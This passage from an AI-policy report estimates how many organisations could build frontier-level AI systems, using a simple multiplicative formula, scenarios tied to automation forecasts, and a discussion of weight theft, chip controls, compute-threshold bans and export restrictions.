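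Compute counts also miss the teams most relevant to this report, so a count of actors has to start from what an actor needs to build a frontier-level system. Magic's two main runs each used less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither would appear in the table. Cognition's SWE-1.7 would not count as a separate model in Epoch AI's forecast, because Cognition trained it from an existing Moonshot model.

### Is the skill already widespread?

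There is a good case that the knowledge needed to build a frontier-level system has already spread. AI methods tend to be simple once someone has found them, and the ideas that might produce the next advance are mostly public. For instance, keeping an agent on course through a long project might take better summaries of its past work, a searchable memory or training on longer tasks, and a well-funded group of competent engineers could try these in turn. Such engineers live all over the world, and on this view most of them trail the frontier only because they lack compute and have not decided to build a frontier model. Compute keeps getting cheaper, and more people will want to build such models as AI becomes more valuable. Published papers, staff who change jobs and theft all help others catch up faster, but none of them is essential.

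Epoch AI's list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, that Epoch AI estimates was trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. This is some evidence that a company outside the technology industry could at least get a large model trained.

But a team that knows which ideas are promising may still be unable to make them work together in a large run. Stanford's researchers had trouble with models the size of GPT-2 even though OpenAI had published the design, and Magic's early large runs kept failing. People learn this skill mainly by doing large runs, which takes compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the resources to study training methods as effectively as company researchers can. So an organisation that can only now afford a large run is likely to be less skilled than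 those that could afford one years ago.

Data and infrastructure are also easy to underestimate. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Power and cooling can take years to arrange. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the leading labs have accumulated know-how "which money alone does not buy".

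National AI programmes are a rough test of whether money is enough to build a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has produced a family of open-weight models called Falcon. Yet the fifty top-ranked models in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite all come from the United States and China. Much of the Emirati money went into data centres and foreign investments, so this doesn't isolate the effect of missing skill, but it does show that a country can have the money for a frontier model without producing one.

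The know-how argument is stronger for matching a fixed level of capability than for matching the current frontier, which also requires people who can find new methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, describes the number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small.

### A worked estimate

The number of actors able and willing to build a given system is

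number able to pay × share with the skill × share who want to × share not blocked by law or chip supply

Take a system as capable as the best of late 2026, and suppose it costs $1 billion to build today. All the numbers that follow are illustrative:

- Five actors can pay $1 billion.
- The cost of the same system falls threefold a year, which brings it to $37 million after three years.
- The number able to pay rises in proportion as the cost falls, so it grows 27-fold, to 135.
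- One in five of them wants to build such a system, and nothing blocks any of them.

If 10% of them have the skill, the result is 135 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 3 actors. If 80% do, it is about 22.

The fall in cost is the only input with much data behind it. A threefold fall each year is near the cautious end of past rates for training runs. That rate is compatible with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that less than $10 million would be enough in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier.

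The starting number of five comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) as the developers with the most compute. More than five organisations could find $1 billion, since Mirendil raised that much with about 20 employees.

Applying the 20% to these five would also leave only one actor today, even if all five had the skill, yet all five are already building large models. The formula therefore works better for counting newcomers. Adding the five to the newcomers gives about 8 actors in the low case and 27 in the high case.

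The assumption that the number of payers rises in proportion is a guess about how money is distributed among possible builders. It would be wrong if, for example, many organisations had $30 million to $50 million to spend on AI but few could risk it all on one model.

The 20% figure for those who want to build is an even weaker guess. Many organisations want the capability but have no reason to build it themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most countries adapt open-weight models with local data, at a fraction of the cost. As those models improve, fewer organisations will train their own.

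Finally, multiplying the shares assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. People who know how to train large models are more likely than others to want to, and more likely to get money from investors. Both correlations would make the true number higher than the formula's estimate.

### Matching the current frontier

When the goal is to match the current frontier, the first term of the formula moves in the opposite direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost is growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion today would grow to $43 billion by the end of 2029.

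The leaders' budgets are already growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Other developers have much less income to pay for such growth. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

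Suppose the five leaders all keep pace, and ten other organisations (an invented number), such as governments and large technology companies, could raise $43 billion. If one in five of them wants to build a frontier system, a skill share of 10% adds 0.2 actors and 80% adds 1.6. The total would be between five and seven, or lower if some of today's leaders drop out.

Even very capable agents would do little to increase the number of developers at the current frontier. In the cost estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Agents that did all of the research staff's work for free would at most halve the cost, while the cost of reaching the frontier more than triples every year.

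### When automation raises the skill share

None of the forecasters who predict automation dates has said how many organisations would then have the skill to build a frontier-level system. The skill shares below are guesses attached to three of their dates:

- **Early:** AI takes over research at the leading lab during 2027, as AI Futures Project now expects, and agents that good go on sale in 2028.
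- **Middle:** The leading lab gets an Automated Coder in about 2029, between the dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April 2026. Teams still need some experts to choose experiments.
- **Late:** There is no Automated Coder until mid-2031, Greenblatt's median in the spring of 2026.

The table applies the formula to matching a fixed capability level, that of the frontier in late 2026. The number of actors able to pay for this is 15 at the end of 2027, 45 at the end of 2028 and 135 at the end of 2029, and one in five of them wants to build such a system.

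| Case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% have the skill: about 1 newcomer | 80%: about 7 | 80%: about 22 |
| Middle | 10%: fewer than 1 | 20%: about 2 | 30%: about 8 |
| Late | 10%: fewer than 1 | 10%: about 1 | 10%: about 3 |

The gap between early and late automation looks large in any one year, but it is modest when measured in time. Raising the skill share from 10% to 80% multiplies the number of actors by eight. A threefold yearly fall in cost does the same in

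log(8) / log(3) = 1.9 years

The formula reaches ten newcomers in spring 2029 with 80% skilled, and in early 2031 with 10% skilled. If the formula is roughly right, the disputed automation dates make a difference of about two years to the date of wide access.

The late case may be too pessimistic, because agents can raise the skill share long before they replace every engineer. Suppose 2,000 people know how to run a frontier-scale training project (another invented number). If each project needs 100 of them, they can staff 20 projects, or 400 if agents reduce the need to five people per project. Mirendil's run, which had a single researcher in charge, suggests this is already happening, though its model was well short of the frontier.

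The early case could be too optimistic if the labs keep their best agents to themselves. A one-year delay would hold the skill share at about 30% until the end of 2028 and cut the number of newcomers by then from seven to about three.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case at the end of 2029, which gives eight newcomers, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Newcomers |
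|---|---|---|
| Share with the skill | 10% to 80% | 3 to 22 |
| Share who want to build | 5% to 50% | 2 to 20 |
| Number able to pay $1 billion today | 5 to 20 | 8 to 32 |
| Yearly fall in cost | 2-fold to 4-fold | 2 to 19 |
| How payers respond to a 27-fold fall in cost | 5-fold to 140-fold increase | 2 to 42 |
| Total cost at the end of 2029 | $370 million to $37 million | 1 to 8 |
| Share not blocked | 0% to 100% | 0 to 8 |

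The number of actors able to pay matters most, because four of these rows feed into it and their errors multiply. It is also the only term that can keep growing, since better agents can't raise the skill share once everyone who can pay has the skill. Another three years of falling costs would multiply the number able to pay by 27 again.

The row for total cost matters because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If the $37 million covers only the final run and a newcomer spends the same share on experiments, the project costs $370 million and the estimate falls to about one newcomer. A team that copies known methods can skip many of those experiments. Mirendil's figure of less than $10 million included preliminary experiments, but it was for a weaker model. The most useful thing to find out is probably how much of the leaders' experimental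 work a follower has to repeat.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more widely than the table covers. Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At 60-fold, a $1 billion system would cost less than $5,000 after three years, and over a million actors could afford it. It is hard to believe that this rate could last several years, but a single year of it would make every date in this estimate much too late.

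### Theft, chip controls and licences

A theft or leak of a finished model's parameters bypasses most of the formula. According to Barnett, a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A stolen training recipe has a smaller effect because, although it raises the skill share and reduces the number of experiments, the thief still has to pay for the training run.

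Chip controls block some buyers completely and raise the price for those who buy smuggled chips or rent computers abroad. If a control doubles teams' costs, half as many can pay under the proportional rule, which delays the spread by about eight months. Controls could do more if they worked through the cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers to cloud services. A few companies could then see and refuse most large training runs.

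The effect of a ban or licensing rule depends on its compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a threshold, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped Magic's $4 million run, while a ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped any run that Epoch AI knows of.

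A fixed threshold also blocks fewer actors as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's range, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. Barnett therefore argues that a lasting limit would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, and that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI can do the research.

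Restrictions on access to AI models mainly affect the skill share, because agents supply much of a small team's skill. The US export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A team in the middle of a training project would have had to switch to weaker agents.

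Such restrictions can also increase the share of actors who want to build. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States had kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. That was enough to make Europe and China build their own systems and Russia revive an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.
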